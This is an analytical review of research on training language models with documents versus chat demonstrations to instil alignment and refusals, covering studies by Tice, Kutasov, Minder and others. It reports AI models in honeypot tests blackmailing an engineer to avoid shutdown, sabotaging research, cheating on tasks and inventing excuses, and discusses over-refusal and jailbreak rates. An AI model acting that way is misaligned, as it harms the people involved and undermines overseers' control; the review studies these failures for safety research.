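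The first row gives salience some support. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout its training ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 20.9% against 33.5%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to correct in post-training. But the improvement began during midtraining, when negative documents still appeared at the same rate, and they have no good explanation for that.

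In the other two rows, negative documents left the model worse than no documents. $S$ is negative there only because the positive documents helped more than the negative ones harmed, which may have nothing to do with salience. OpenAI also added its documents late, so if salience were the only cause, $G$ should be much smaller in these rows.

The filtering result is also awkward for the hypothesis. If thinking about misalignment helps a model to avoid it, removing nearly all text about AI should have made the model worse, but the filtered model did better both before and after post-training. (Removing *harmful* web pages had the opposite effect in Maini and colleagues' refusal experiments, so exposure may help with some kinds of bad behavior and not others.)

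It is also unclear what good behavior OpenAI's models could have learned, since the reinforcement learning only rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, code and reasoning. Still, scores on most of the chat tests rose during this training, which affected these scores more than the choice of documents did.

At least two other explanations would fit OpenAI's results. The documents describe AI systems under evaluation, so a model trained on them may be better at detecting when it is being tested, and may behave better for that reason. The researchers list this as something to control for. The improvement could also come from additional training of any kind, because the comparison model received none. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would show whether the documents' subject makes a difference.

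### How close the test was to the training text

Tice and colleagues found large effects, but they used documents derived from the test. For each article question, thousands of documents covered the same dilemma and presented the same choice as the one an AI makes. This is a reasonable way to test whether descriptions can have any effect, but it probably produces close to the largest effect one could expect.

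The textbook questions only partly address this objection. They describe new situations, but the same model wrote them, in the same two-option format and about many of the same dangers. In the aligned option, the AI usually reports something to its overseers or accepts a restriction. In many of the published examples, that option also ends by admitting a downside ("even though this might…"), while the misaligned option ends with a justification ("since this would…"). A model that had learned only that AI systems in documents accept downsides and report problems could score very well on both sets.

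The midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the models had plenty of practice using what they knew to pick an answer. Picking the description of a choice from a list is fairly similar to describing that choice. Writing a reply to a user, or deciding halfway through a programming task not to cheat, is less like anything in the documents.

Tice and colleagues also tried less closely matched text. They rewrote 5,219 works of public-domain fiction to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and added them to midtraining in place of the targeted documents. Although the fiction came to 881 million tokens, more than the targeted documents, it reduced misaligned choices far less. Stories about a specially named persona also did worse than the targeted documents.

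The researchers think similarity to the test may be the main reason. They also suggest that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalize from a helpful raft companion to an AI that could escape its developers' control. Fiction itself is probably not the problem, because the targeted documents included science fiction passages and film summaries.

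This objection applies less to Hu and colleagues' result. Their documents made general claims about reward hacking, and they tested the model on requests for phone reviews and donor lists. The effects were a few percentage points, compared with 36 in *Alignment Pretraining*. The experiments differ in too many other ways for us to attribute the gap to similarity alone, but as in OpenAI's results, the effects were smaller when the test was further from the documents.

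### What this means for refusals

Tice and colleagues did not measure refusal rates or attack success. The closest they come to a harmful user request is a personality test question in which a user asks an AI whether it would be okay to destroy someone's business in revenge. The possible answers range from a calm conversation to hacking, but none is a refusal. Positive documents lowered the base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on the personality test, and post-training removed most of the differences between models.

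A few of the misalignment questions involve refusing. In one, the AI's operators want it to find ways to keep running after an independent body orders a shutdown, and the aligned choice is to refuse and report them. In other questions, refusing is the misaligned choice. Examples include refusing to recommend a painful but lifesaving procedure for an unconscious patient, and withholding ideas from researchers who are building misaligned models to study them. Training on documents made from such questions would teach a model to support human oversight, whether that requires refusing or helping.

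OpenAI's tests of rule compliance and harmful advice probably included some requests that a model should refuse, but OpenAI reports only overall scores. Positive and negative documents about AI gave similar results on both tests. This gives little support to the idea that reading about honest, cooperative AI systems makes a model without safety training much more likely to refuse such requests.

Tice and colleagues' post-training included over 100,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse such as toxic or dangerous requests. When the prompt described the model only as an AI assistant, this training lowered the ordinary model's misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 41%. Demonstrations about misuse, along with everything else in post-training, therefore seem to have had little effect on choices about deception and control, while descriptions of those topics had a much larger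 effect. If topic matters this much, documents about oversight may have equally little effect on how a model responds to a request to write a phishing email.

Refusals also have to be selective, whereas the AI in most of these documents should behave well every time. Some evidence suggests that documents can teach conditional behavior. In follow-up work with Geodesic, Young midtrained the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron on documents in which AI systems can be misaligned in a specially marked mode and are otherwise aligned. He reports that the misalignment generalized selectively, as the documents described. But a special marker is much easier for a model to recognize than Dell's intentions.

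A developer could apply the same method to refusals. The starting question would be what an AI does when someone asks for an email from Northfield Bank that collects passwords. The documents would be a few thousand articles, lectures and stories in which the AI declines. A model trained on them would very likely pick "decline" from two options. OpenAI's results are a reason to also send the model Dell's message in an ordinary chat. A harmless request for a real bank newsletter would show whether it refuses that too.

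## Which works better when both are tried on similar models?

Neither form works better on every measure. In experiments at Anthropic, training on a small set of example conversations almost eliminated blackmail and sabotage in tests, but only after a model had carefully rewritten the assistant's replies. Documents taught a model its developer's principles better than chats with the same content did, and training on both often worked better than training on one. No published study appears to have trained similar models on the same refusals in both forms, so most of this evidence concerns other behavior.

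### Declining to blackmail

The main case began with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes failed honeypot evaluations, tests that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Two other tests offered a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

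The obvious remedy was to demonstrate the right behavior. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant declined the offer. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%, even though the offers were much like those in the test.

They then gave the model extra instructions while it generated each reply, for example to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules, and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, because some of the measurements barely changed when every dataset had exactly 8,000.

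Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their published samples suggest a slightly different conclusion, since the ordinary transcripts also included reasons. In one, an AI that inspects damaged ships declines to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity", but it spends most of its reply on how much its own goals would suffer if the rival won. In a sample made with the extra instructions, another AI considers falsifying performance data. It goes through the company's rules and its own objections to deception, then plans to document the problem and challenge the flawed decision openly. The second reply has both better reasons and a better plan, so a model could be learning from either.

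The text before the reply also mattered. The researchers report that misalignment fell further when well-behaved replies in the training data followed one of the instructions, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The reply is the same, but the model learns to give it under more pressure.

### Advice to someone else

The most efficient dataset contained no honeypots. In its chats, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer, as in the power-grid conversation described earlier. With 3 million tokens of these chats, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result of the 85-million-token honeypot set.

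This is stronger evidence than the 3% result because the test differed so much from the training. The assistant in the training chats only talks, while the agent in the tests has tools and faces the dilemma itself. The advice-trained model also had the best overall misbehavior score in a broader automated assessment, where training on honeypots had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same weakness of honeypot training. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on the synthetic honeypots, but it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

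Most of the benefit came from rewriting the replies in the chats. The researchers gave Claude each generated reply along with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, and asked for a version that fitted the constitution better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly below the original 22%. Leaving out a similar step for the user's messages raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The researchers say that rewriting the replies cut the rate 19-fold, which implies about 1% for the full method, but they say elsewhere that the rate fell to zero.

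The model had already been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote the replies that led to 19%. Rewriting could have changed the recommendation, the explanation, the tone or all of these, so the result shows that the quality of a demonstration matters, but not which changes made the difference. A version with the rewritten recommendations but no explanations would have directly tested the claim about reasons.

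Work on refusals gives that claim some support. Kim and Kim's models resisted disguised attacks better after training on reasons than on a refusal phrase alone, and the Moral Education articles lowered compliance when Maini and colleagues added them to refusal dialogues. Neither result shows whether advice can teach a model to refuse. In the phishing case, the equivalent chat would be an employee asking what to do about a boss who wants a fake email from Northfield Bank. A model trained on many such chats might refuse when Dell asks for the email himself, but Kutasov and colleagues tested honeypots, not requests like his.

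### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic based its documents on a different diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI, and the pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about machines that turn on people. Training on better stories about AI might change that expectation.

In the first test, one base model trained on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories and then on a general set of chats. The comparison model trained only on the chats. The stories portrayed an AI that follows the constitution and did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, but they still reduced misalignment significantly.

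The researchers then scaled up the training data with blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution. A mixture of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried.

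Kutasov and colleagues separately tested about 12,000 more stories, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI has what they call good mental health. A narrator describes how the AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a hard conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers admit that any set of stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

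It is tempting to rank these results against the transcripts, but the ranking depends on how one measures a reduction:

| Training text | Before | After | Drop in points | Share of failures removed | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of good behavior | 22% | 15% | 7 | 32% | 0.47 |
| Transcripts with better reasoning | 22% | 3% | 19 | 86% | 2.21 |
| Documents and stories | 65% | 19% | 46 | 71% | 2.07 |

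Documents rank first in points, and the better transcripts rank first on the other two scales. The comparison is unfair on any scale because the starting models were so different. The 22% is an average over three tests for Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through Anthropic's safety training. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in a model that had little training as an assistant. Such a model probably has many failures that almost any good training would fix, while those that remain in a finished assistant may be harder to remove. The documents also contained roughly ten times as many tokens as the transcripts.

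### The same text as a document and as a chat

One of Anthropic's experiments changes the format of the training text but little else. The researchers used the conversion described earlier to turn documents about Claude into the assistant's answers in chats. They converted several kinds of document, including some about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others about how Claude tends to behave in practice. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

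This avoids the unequal training that affects many comparisons of the two formats. Even if the loss covers only the assistant's reply, the reply contains almost the whole document, so both models train on a similar number of tokens.

For every kind of document, models trained on the documents recalled facts about the constitution better than models trained on the chat version, and they did better on a test for hallucination (making up information). They were only slightly better on open-ended questions. The result is surprising because the chat-trained models had practiced answering questions on this subject.

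Kutasov and colleagues explain the advantage of documents by what a model usually learns from each format. It picks up facts from pretraining documents, while chats mostly teach it how to use those facts. If a chat contains a fact the model doesn't know, training could teach the model that fact, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic. The gap should be smaller on the open-ended questions because they depend more on behavior, which chats train well. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it, and they write that they don't fully understand why documents worked better.

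They also don't report how often the chat-trained models chose blackmail. Among models trained on documents, those that recalled more of the constitution tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But many of these models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behavior separately. The pattern also may not hold for models that learned the constitution from chats.

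A study of Gemini suggests it might not. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers wrote a list of good traits and used it to make two kinds of training data for Gemini 3 Flash. One kind is documents, such as forum threads, emails and research papers, that describe a world in which Gemini has the traits. The other is chats in which an assistant acts on them. The documents and chats share the same traits but not the same wording, so the comparison is looser than Anthropic's, but it measures behavior as well as knowledge.

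Documents were much better than chats alone at getting the model to name the traits when asked an abstract question, such as which values are important. Chats improved behavior more consistently, helping on all four alignment tests, while documents helped on most. In one test, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to endorse his delusions. In another, an auditor has five turns to push the model into violating a trait. The early document-trained models could recall the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much like the models that could describe Pangolin but didn't answer in German.

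Google DeepMind also found documents harder to use. The team worked for weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. This damage can be mistaken for good behavior, because an agent that can no longer use its tools may give a made-up excuse for not using them, which a test can count as a refusal. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help.

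Chats also had side effects. When the team used them to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, it began asking for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but nearly all ended in a question to the user. The researchers explained that a model that sees too many cases of "if X then Y" can reduce its loss by learning "always do Y". The same could happen with refusals in either format. If every user in the training text asks for something harmful, a model can learn to refuse without learning to tell Dell's request from an ordinary one.

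### Concern for animals

The widest gap in favor of documents comes from *Alignment midtraining for animals*. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs, all favorable to animals. They scored the models on 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A judge model decided whether each reply met criteria such as acknowledging evidence that an animal can suffer, weighing trade-offs and suggesting practical ways to reduce harm. Both models then received further training on general instructions unrelated to animals.

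| Stage | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before general training | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| After 2,500 general examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| After 5,000 general examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The first 2,500 general examples removed 83% of the gap. The remaining 6.2 points were still statistically significant, but the 0.5 points left at the end were not.

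Both models improved between the second row and the third, and the last part of the gap closed because the other model improved more than the document-trained one. The researchers are unsure why general instructions would make a model more compassionate to animals, and suspect a structural difference between their own pairs and the general data. Length is a good candidate. The answers in their pairs were very short, and a model that has learned to answer so briefly has little room to cite evidence, weigh trade-offs and offer alternatives. General training could then raise its score just by making its replies longer. If so, some of the original 36 points came from the length of the replies instead of the model's values.

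Another of their results suggests the same thing. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, higher than the 40.4% scored by the model trained on the animal pairs. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the pairs taught the model little that the test could detect.

In a summary of their study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) call document-trained values "substantially more durable than instruction-tuned values", but their scores hardly support this. The document-trained model lost 29 points in the first round of general training, while the instruction-tuned model lost none. The document-trained model had also been given far more tokens to learn from. Its score also depended on which model wrote the documents. With the same templates, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% and those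 by Grok-4-Fast to 37.3%, a larger gap than the one between the document-trained and instruction-tuned models after the first round of general training.

The documents had no significant effect on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. More concern for animals did not make the model more likely to refuse. A model that declined to discuss animals would have scored poorly on the main test.

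### First person and third person in pretraining

Two experiments come closer to varying only the form of the text. In the ship-dispatching test, Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of two rules with the same amount of description, and the documents helped less. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared first-person and third-person comments within pretraining documents.

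Minder and his colleagues took about 10% of their pretraining documents, including all those that a classifier rated as harmful. At a random point in each, they inserted a special marker for the assistant, followed by a short comment (53 tokens on average) in which the assistant reflects on the text so far in light of a written constitution. In a web page that explains how to imitate a bank's emails, the comment might be: "I wouldn't help anyone do this, because the people who trust the email could lose their savings."

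These comments fall between the two categories. They aren't refusals, because nobody in the document has asked the assistant for anything. But the assistant speaks in its own voice, after the same kind of marker that later precedes its replies, so they are much closer to demonstrations than an article about AI systems would be.

The models compared each had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The model with first-person comments did best on multiple-choice questions about the constitution. The model with third-person comments did about as well as one with no comments, although it was slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. Replacing the comments with plain summaries gave a similar result.

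This is the most direct evidence that the speaker's point of view can matter in pretraining. But every model then went through the same chat training, in which the assistant's replies also included first-person reflections, so the first-person comments had the advantage of resembling the later training. In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues found that such a match had a large effect on choices in moral dilemmas and a much smaller one on the constitution questions, so it may not account for all of the difference.

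In one variation, the comments also gave reasons for refusing. This improved the model's choices in moral dilemmas, but lowered its scores on the constitution questions and made it less resistant to jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues don't explain why. The result suggests that text about refusing doesn't always make a model refuse more reliably.

They also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on refusal dialogues and moral education articles. It resisted jailbreaks better than the models with comments, but it had ten times as much pretraining text. It also refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while the models with comments refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. They then gave SafeLM's base model their own chat training. Its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3%, and it became easier to jailbreak. Much of SafeLM's tendency to refuse both harmful and harmless requests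 therefore seems to have come from its post-training rather than from the dialogues in its pretraining data.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results

Anthropic's documents cut blackmail by more than two-thirds, while OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference in realistic tests. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
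| Content | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | AI systems making a good choice in a dilemma |
| Amount | Over 300 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| AI in the documents | Often Claude | Unnamed, or with an invented name |
| Chat data before the tests | General chats with a little safety data | No safety data |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for harmless behavior | Rewards for correct answers in math, code and similar tasks |
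| Comparison | A model without the documents | The same, and a model with documents about misbehaving AI |

The amount of text can't explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw a large effect with about as many.

The last row matters for this comparison. On the chat tests, OpenAI's positive documents never did worse than no documents, and they looked ineffective mainly because the negative ones usually did about as well. Anthropic had no model trained on negative documents, so some of the fall from 65% to 19% could come from training on any text about AI ethics, or simply from more training.

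The results also agree where the tests overlap. Both laboratories used versions of the same blackmail scenario, and OpenAI's positive documents did help in that scenario. That scenario was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's models did not improve during reinforcement learning.

Some of OpenAI's other tests, such as the impossible programming tasks, measured behavior that Anthropic makes no claims about. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages it.

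The later training is probably the most important remaining difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of good behavior and then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, so the documents influenced what they learned from later examples of good behavior. OpenAI's models had no such examples because they received no safety training, and this would hide any effect of this kind.

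Content could matter too. A discussion of a constitution gives general principles and applies them to many situations, while each of OpenAI's documents describes a single choice and the reasons for it. OpenAI lists other kinds of text worth trying, including documents about a model's specification and demonstrations of reasoning about it. No experiment has tried both sets of documents on the same model, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to content and how much to later training or the AI's name.

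### Training on both

Anthropic combines the methods in practice. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the documents' effect would last by giving four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning for harmless behavior. Before that, the first version was trained only on general chats. The other three were trained on constitution documents and then on either general chats, high-quality harmlessness chats, or chats about the model's values. The advantage of the documents and good chats persisted through reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that the methods reinforced one another.

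The design can't show whether good chats need the documents. Let $m_0$ be the misalignment rate with neither, $m_D$ the rate with documents, $m_C$ the rate with high-quality chats, and $m_{DC}$ the rate with both. The interaction is

$$I = (m_{DC} - m_D) - (m_C - m_0).$$

If $I$ is negative, the chats help more after the documents than they would alone. If it is zero, the two effects are additive. Anthropic didn't train a version with the high-quality chats but without the documents, so $m_C$ is missing. This matters because 3 million tokens of advice had already brought a different model down to about 1%, so the documents might add very little.

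Google DeepMind tried the documents alone, the chats alone, and both together. Adding the documents to the chats often improved results further, though not on every test.

Minder and colleagues' findings are more relevant to refusals. They varied the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60%. A few examples made the models much harder to jailbreak, but going beyond 5% brought only modest gains. No amount had much effect on how the models answered the constitution questions or chose in moral dilemmas. The comments in pretraining improved all three. When the researchers added the comments only at the end of pretraining, the models resisted jailbreaks at least as well but lost most of the improvement in values.

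However, early comments did not make refusals last. After further training on chemistry lessons, the models complied with 20% to 60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%, and seeing comments from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models pretrained on refusal dialogues kept more of their refusals after mathematics training. Models may need to practice refusing in pretraining to get this benefit, and comments on harmful text may not be enough. This is only a possibility, because the experiments used different models, later training and tests.

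Reinforcement learning can also improve behavior broadly without any documents. Kutasov and colleagues started with training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and the model then improved faster on the honeypot tests. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of measures, including some outside the areas they trained on. If a few demonstrations don't generalize, a developer could therefore try more varied training tasks before turning to descriptions of AI behavior.

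Adding demonstrations can weaken what a model learned from documents. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and described its rules in 50 million tokens of documents. They then fine-tuned models on example solutions that used four of the rules and left out four others. At every model size, the models got better at the four rules in the examples and worse at the other four, which surprised the researchers. The examples may have taught the models to leave those rules out. Similarly, in the earlier example of phishing and stalking, chats that show an AI refusing only phishing might make it less likely to refuse stalking than before.

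## When does a model take the described AI to be itself?

A description of an AI system changes a model's replies only if the model connects that AI with the character it is replying as. When a refusal appears in the assistant's turn, that connection is largely already there, because the assistant is the one refusing. For descriptions, the connection can come from a shared name, the category "AI assistant" or later chat training, but it is often incomplete. The described character may not need to be an AI, since a 2026 study found that assistants pick up habits from human characters who behave like assistants.

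### Self-locating knowledge

*Taken out of context* explains the missing step with an analogy from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and doesn't know who he is. He reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a medicine every day for a severe health problem, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. He lacks self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of who in the world he is.

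A model trained on the sentence "AI systems refuse to write phishing messages" can have the same gap. But a language model writes the words of many speakers, so "itself" needs some care here. For Dell's request, what matters is whether the model applies the sentence to the speaker whose turn comes next. We can write this as a sum over the characters $k$ who might be speaking:

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\; p(\text{refusal} \mid k, x),$$

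where $x$ is the prompt, including the marker for the assistant's turn. Suppose that documents raise the refusal rate of a certain kind of AI from 40% to 90%, and that the model gives a 30% probability to the assistant being that kind of AI. The assistant's refusal rate then rises by 15 points. If the prompt made it certain that the assistant was that kind of AI, the rate would rise by 50. Training on a transcript in the assistant's turn raises the left side directly, whoever the model infers the speaker to be. (This is a simplification. A model need not keep its characters separate, and training on one can change the others.)

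The researchers who drew the analogy were unsure which stage of training would give a model self-locating knowledge. In pretraining, a model learns to predict documents that people wrote, and it gets no extra reward for accurate statements about itself. Post-training can reward such statements, but it uses far less data. They judged that base models like GPT-3 did not yet know that they were language models.

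Their own chatbot tests mostly avoided the problem by naming the chatbot in the prompt. In those tests, average scores were much lower when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the company's name was a less effective cue than the chatbot's own name.

### A shared name

The name given to an AI also affects behavior that a model learned mainly as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a honeypot test in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and they varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

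Their explanation is that another name detaches the model from the Claude character that safety training shaped, so it falls back on the expectations about AIs it learned in pretraining. At the time, that safety training was mostly ordinary chats in which the assistant behaved well. If the explanation is right, good behavior depends partly on the assistant's name even when it is trained in the assistant's own turn. But the test can't show how much of the effect comes from those chats, because pretraining text also describes Claude as a safety-trained assistant. An unfamiliar name could also make the scenario read more like fiction.

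This matters for refusals because businesses often rename the assistant. If a developer trains a model on documents in which Claude declines to write phishing emails, and Dell's employer deploys the model with the instruction "You are Corva", the documents might have less effect on its reply to Dell. Kutasov and colleagues tested sabotage, so it is still unknown whether a new name also weakens refusals of this kind.

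Kutasov and colleagues found a second gap after training models on documents about Claude's constitution. The models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The gap remained when the later chats included good answers that followed the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model with much more training. The researchers conclude that the models still don't fully attach to the Claude persona.

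That reading fits the amnesia analogy, but a simpler one is possible. A question about Claude resembles the documents, which discuss Claude in the third person, while a question about "you" resembles chats. The two wordings could lead the model to draw on different training text, even if it reliably answers "Claude" when asked for its name. One could test this by having the model state its name before asking what it thinks. If the gap closed, the model would have been missing the link between itself and Claude. Otherwise, the wording would more likely be the cause.

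A developer could write about AI systems in general instead, and hope the model counts the assistant among them. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents about Claude, documents about AIs in general, and documents claiming that an AI which follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in others. The most effective ones imitated pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcasts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. Among these documents, style seems to have mattered more than which AI they were about.

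### A shared category

A model can connect a described AI to itself just because both are AIs, even without training to make that connection. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, which mentioned not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model knew that the assistant was an AI and filled in the kind of secret goal an AI would have in a story. Because the opening words had already committed it to some secret goal, the example shows where the model got the specific goal but is little evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

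Tice and colleagues relied on the same link in their main experiment with documents about good AI systems. Their prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant, and many of the questions also made this clear, for instance by asking the model to design its own successor. Dell's message contains no such hint. Dell could have sent it to a colleague, and only the marker for the assistant's turn indicates that an AI should answer.

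In an appendix, Tice and colleagues also tried to build a persona that was not an "AI assistant". They named a character with a special token, a symbol reserved for this purpose, so that the model had no earlier associations with the name. They added 28,872 stories about this character to midtraining. The character followed a list of principles for a good AI, and the stories covered many places, periods and conflicts, often with someone else as the main character. At test time, the prompt explicitly linked the model to the character by telling the model that it was the special token.

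The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues report that the model trained on the stories, when prompted as the special token, made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. They take this as some evidence that training can give good habits to personas other than the AI assistant. But they had also removed most discussion of AI from that model's training text, and this filtering alone lowered the rate of misaligned choices, so it could explain some or all of the improvement.

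One of their explanations for the weak result is the stories' low information density. The stories totaled 346 million tokens, or about 12,000 each, and much of that text was about plot, scenery and other characters. The targeted documents averaged about 740 tokens and dealt almost entirely with what an AI does in a dilemma. If a twentieth of the story text described the character's conduct, the model would have had about 17 million such tokens to learn from, compared with roughly 500 million in the targeted set.

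The stories differed from the articles both in form and in how much conduct they described per token. They also used a different name for the character and were further from the test questions. So a poor result could mean that fiction is a bad way to teach conduct, that these stories contained too little of it, or that a model learns less about an unfamiliar symbol than about "the AI". Tice and colleagues suggest generating special-token documents from the same source as their main set, which would isolate the effect of the name. Isolating the effect of fiction would also require short stories with as much description per token as the articles.

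### Attaching a persona through chat training

A developer can also link the described AI to the model later, when the model learns to chat. In what Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*, pretraining teaches the model a persona and post-training attaches it to the assistant. Their pretraining comments on web pages, described earlier, were in the first person and followed a marker for the assistant, which made binding more likely to work than it would be with third-person documents.

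Experiments with 3-billion-parameter models tested what binding depends on. One comparison replaced ordinary chat replies with replies that expressed the same persona as the comments. Another replaced the usual chat marker with the one from pretraining. Any model might benefit from better replies, so the gain of a model that had never seen the comments was subtracted.

The extra gain on moral dilemmas described earlier came almost entirely from matching the replies. Matching the marker made little difference, and neither change helped much with jailbreaks. Evidently, the assistant had to sound like the persona from pretraining, and not just share its marker, before the model's choices changed. Timing also mattered, because a model trained on the comments only at the end of pretraining gained no more from matching than a model trained without them.

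Minder and colleagues also tested whether specific content from pretraining carries over into the assistant's replies. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every chat example that cited it. A model without the comments never cited the missing article. The model with the comments still cited it at 21% of the usual rate on average, and did so for four of the five articles. It could only have learned of these articles in pretraining, so some of what the persona said there carried over to the assistant. However, citing a rule is easier than following it, and the remaining chats taught the model to cite articles in general.

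When the researchers changed the marker only at test time, every model became much easier to jailbreak, but answers about the constitution and moral dilemmas barely changed. They conclude that values sit deeper than refusals. However, they scored values by the probabilities of fixed answer options and jailbreaks by the text that the model wrote, and an unfamiliar marker might disturb free writing more. Still, refusals learned from demonstrations may weaken when the marker changes. Training in the assistant's turn attaches a refusal to the assistant, but the model may partly recognize the assistant by its marker.

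### Human characters who resemble the assistant

All of these links assume that the described character is at least an AI. *Story Imprinting* removed that assumption by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on stories with only human characters. In one set of 6,000 stories, a person asks a helper for advice. The helper gives good advice in all but 100 of the stories, where the person asking turns rude and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of chats where a user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on only the harmless stories. It never did so when the user stayed polite, so it had learned a behavior that, like refusing, is conditional.

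The harmful advice appears in these stories as direct speech, so they contain demonstrations by a human character. In another experiment's stories, a helper gives correct advice about spreadsheets, and the narration suggests through body language that the helper likes or dislikes the work. When the researchers made Kimi-K2.6 choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, it picked the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after the "likes" stories, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after the "dislikes" stories. No character had stated a preference, so an attitude that was only described had changed the model's own choices.

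To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers gave different types of character different quirks. In one dataset, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters talk about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of chats and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. (These figures average over runs with the quirks swapped, in case bees are easier to learn than crows.) The gap shrank to about 30% versus 20% when polite characters who asked for help instead of giving it replaced the dismissive ones. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the pattern. The researchers call this the affinity effect.

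In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. If that holds up, a developer who wants Corva's refusal to transfer should focus less on calling her an AI and more on making her helpful and polite like the assistant.

The method limits what can be concluded about pretraining. In most runs, the training text was a chat in which a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it, so every story was already in the assistant's turn. The affinity effect largely reappeared in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents, but transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers mixed in pretraining-like text.

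### Refusals under changing names

The same question applies to Maini and colleagues' RefuseWeb dialogues, which demonstrate refusals, but where the speaker who refuses may be a teacher, a student or someone with a personal name. Varying the speaker could spread refusal across many characters, including the assistant, or it could weaken the link between refusal and the assistant in particular. Nobody appears to have tested this.

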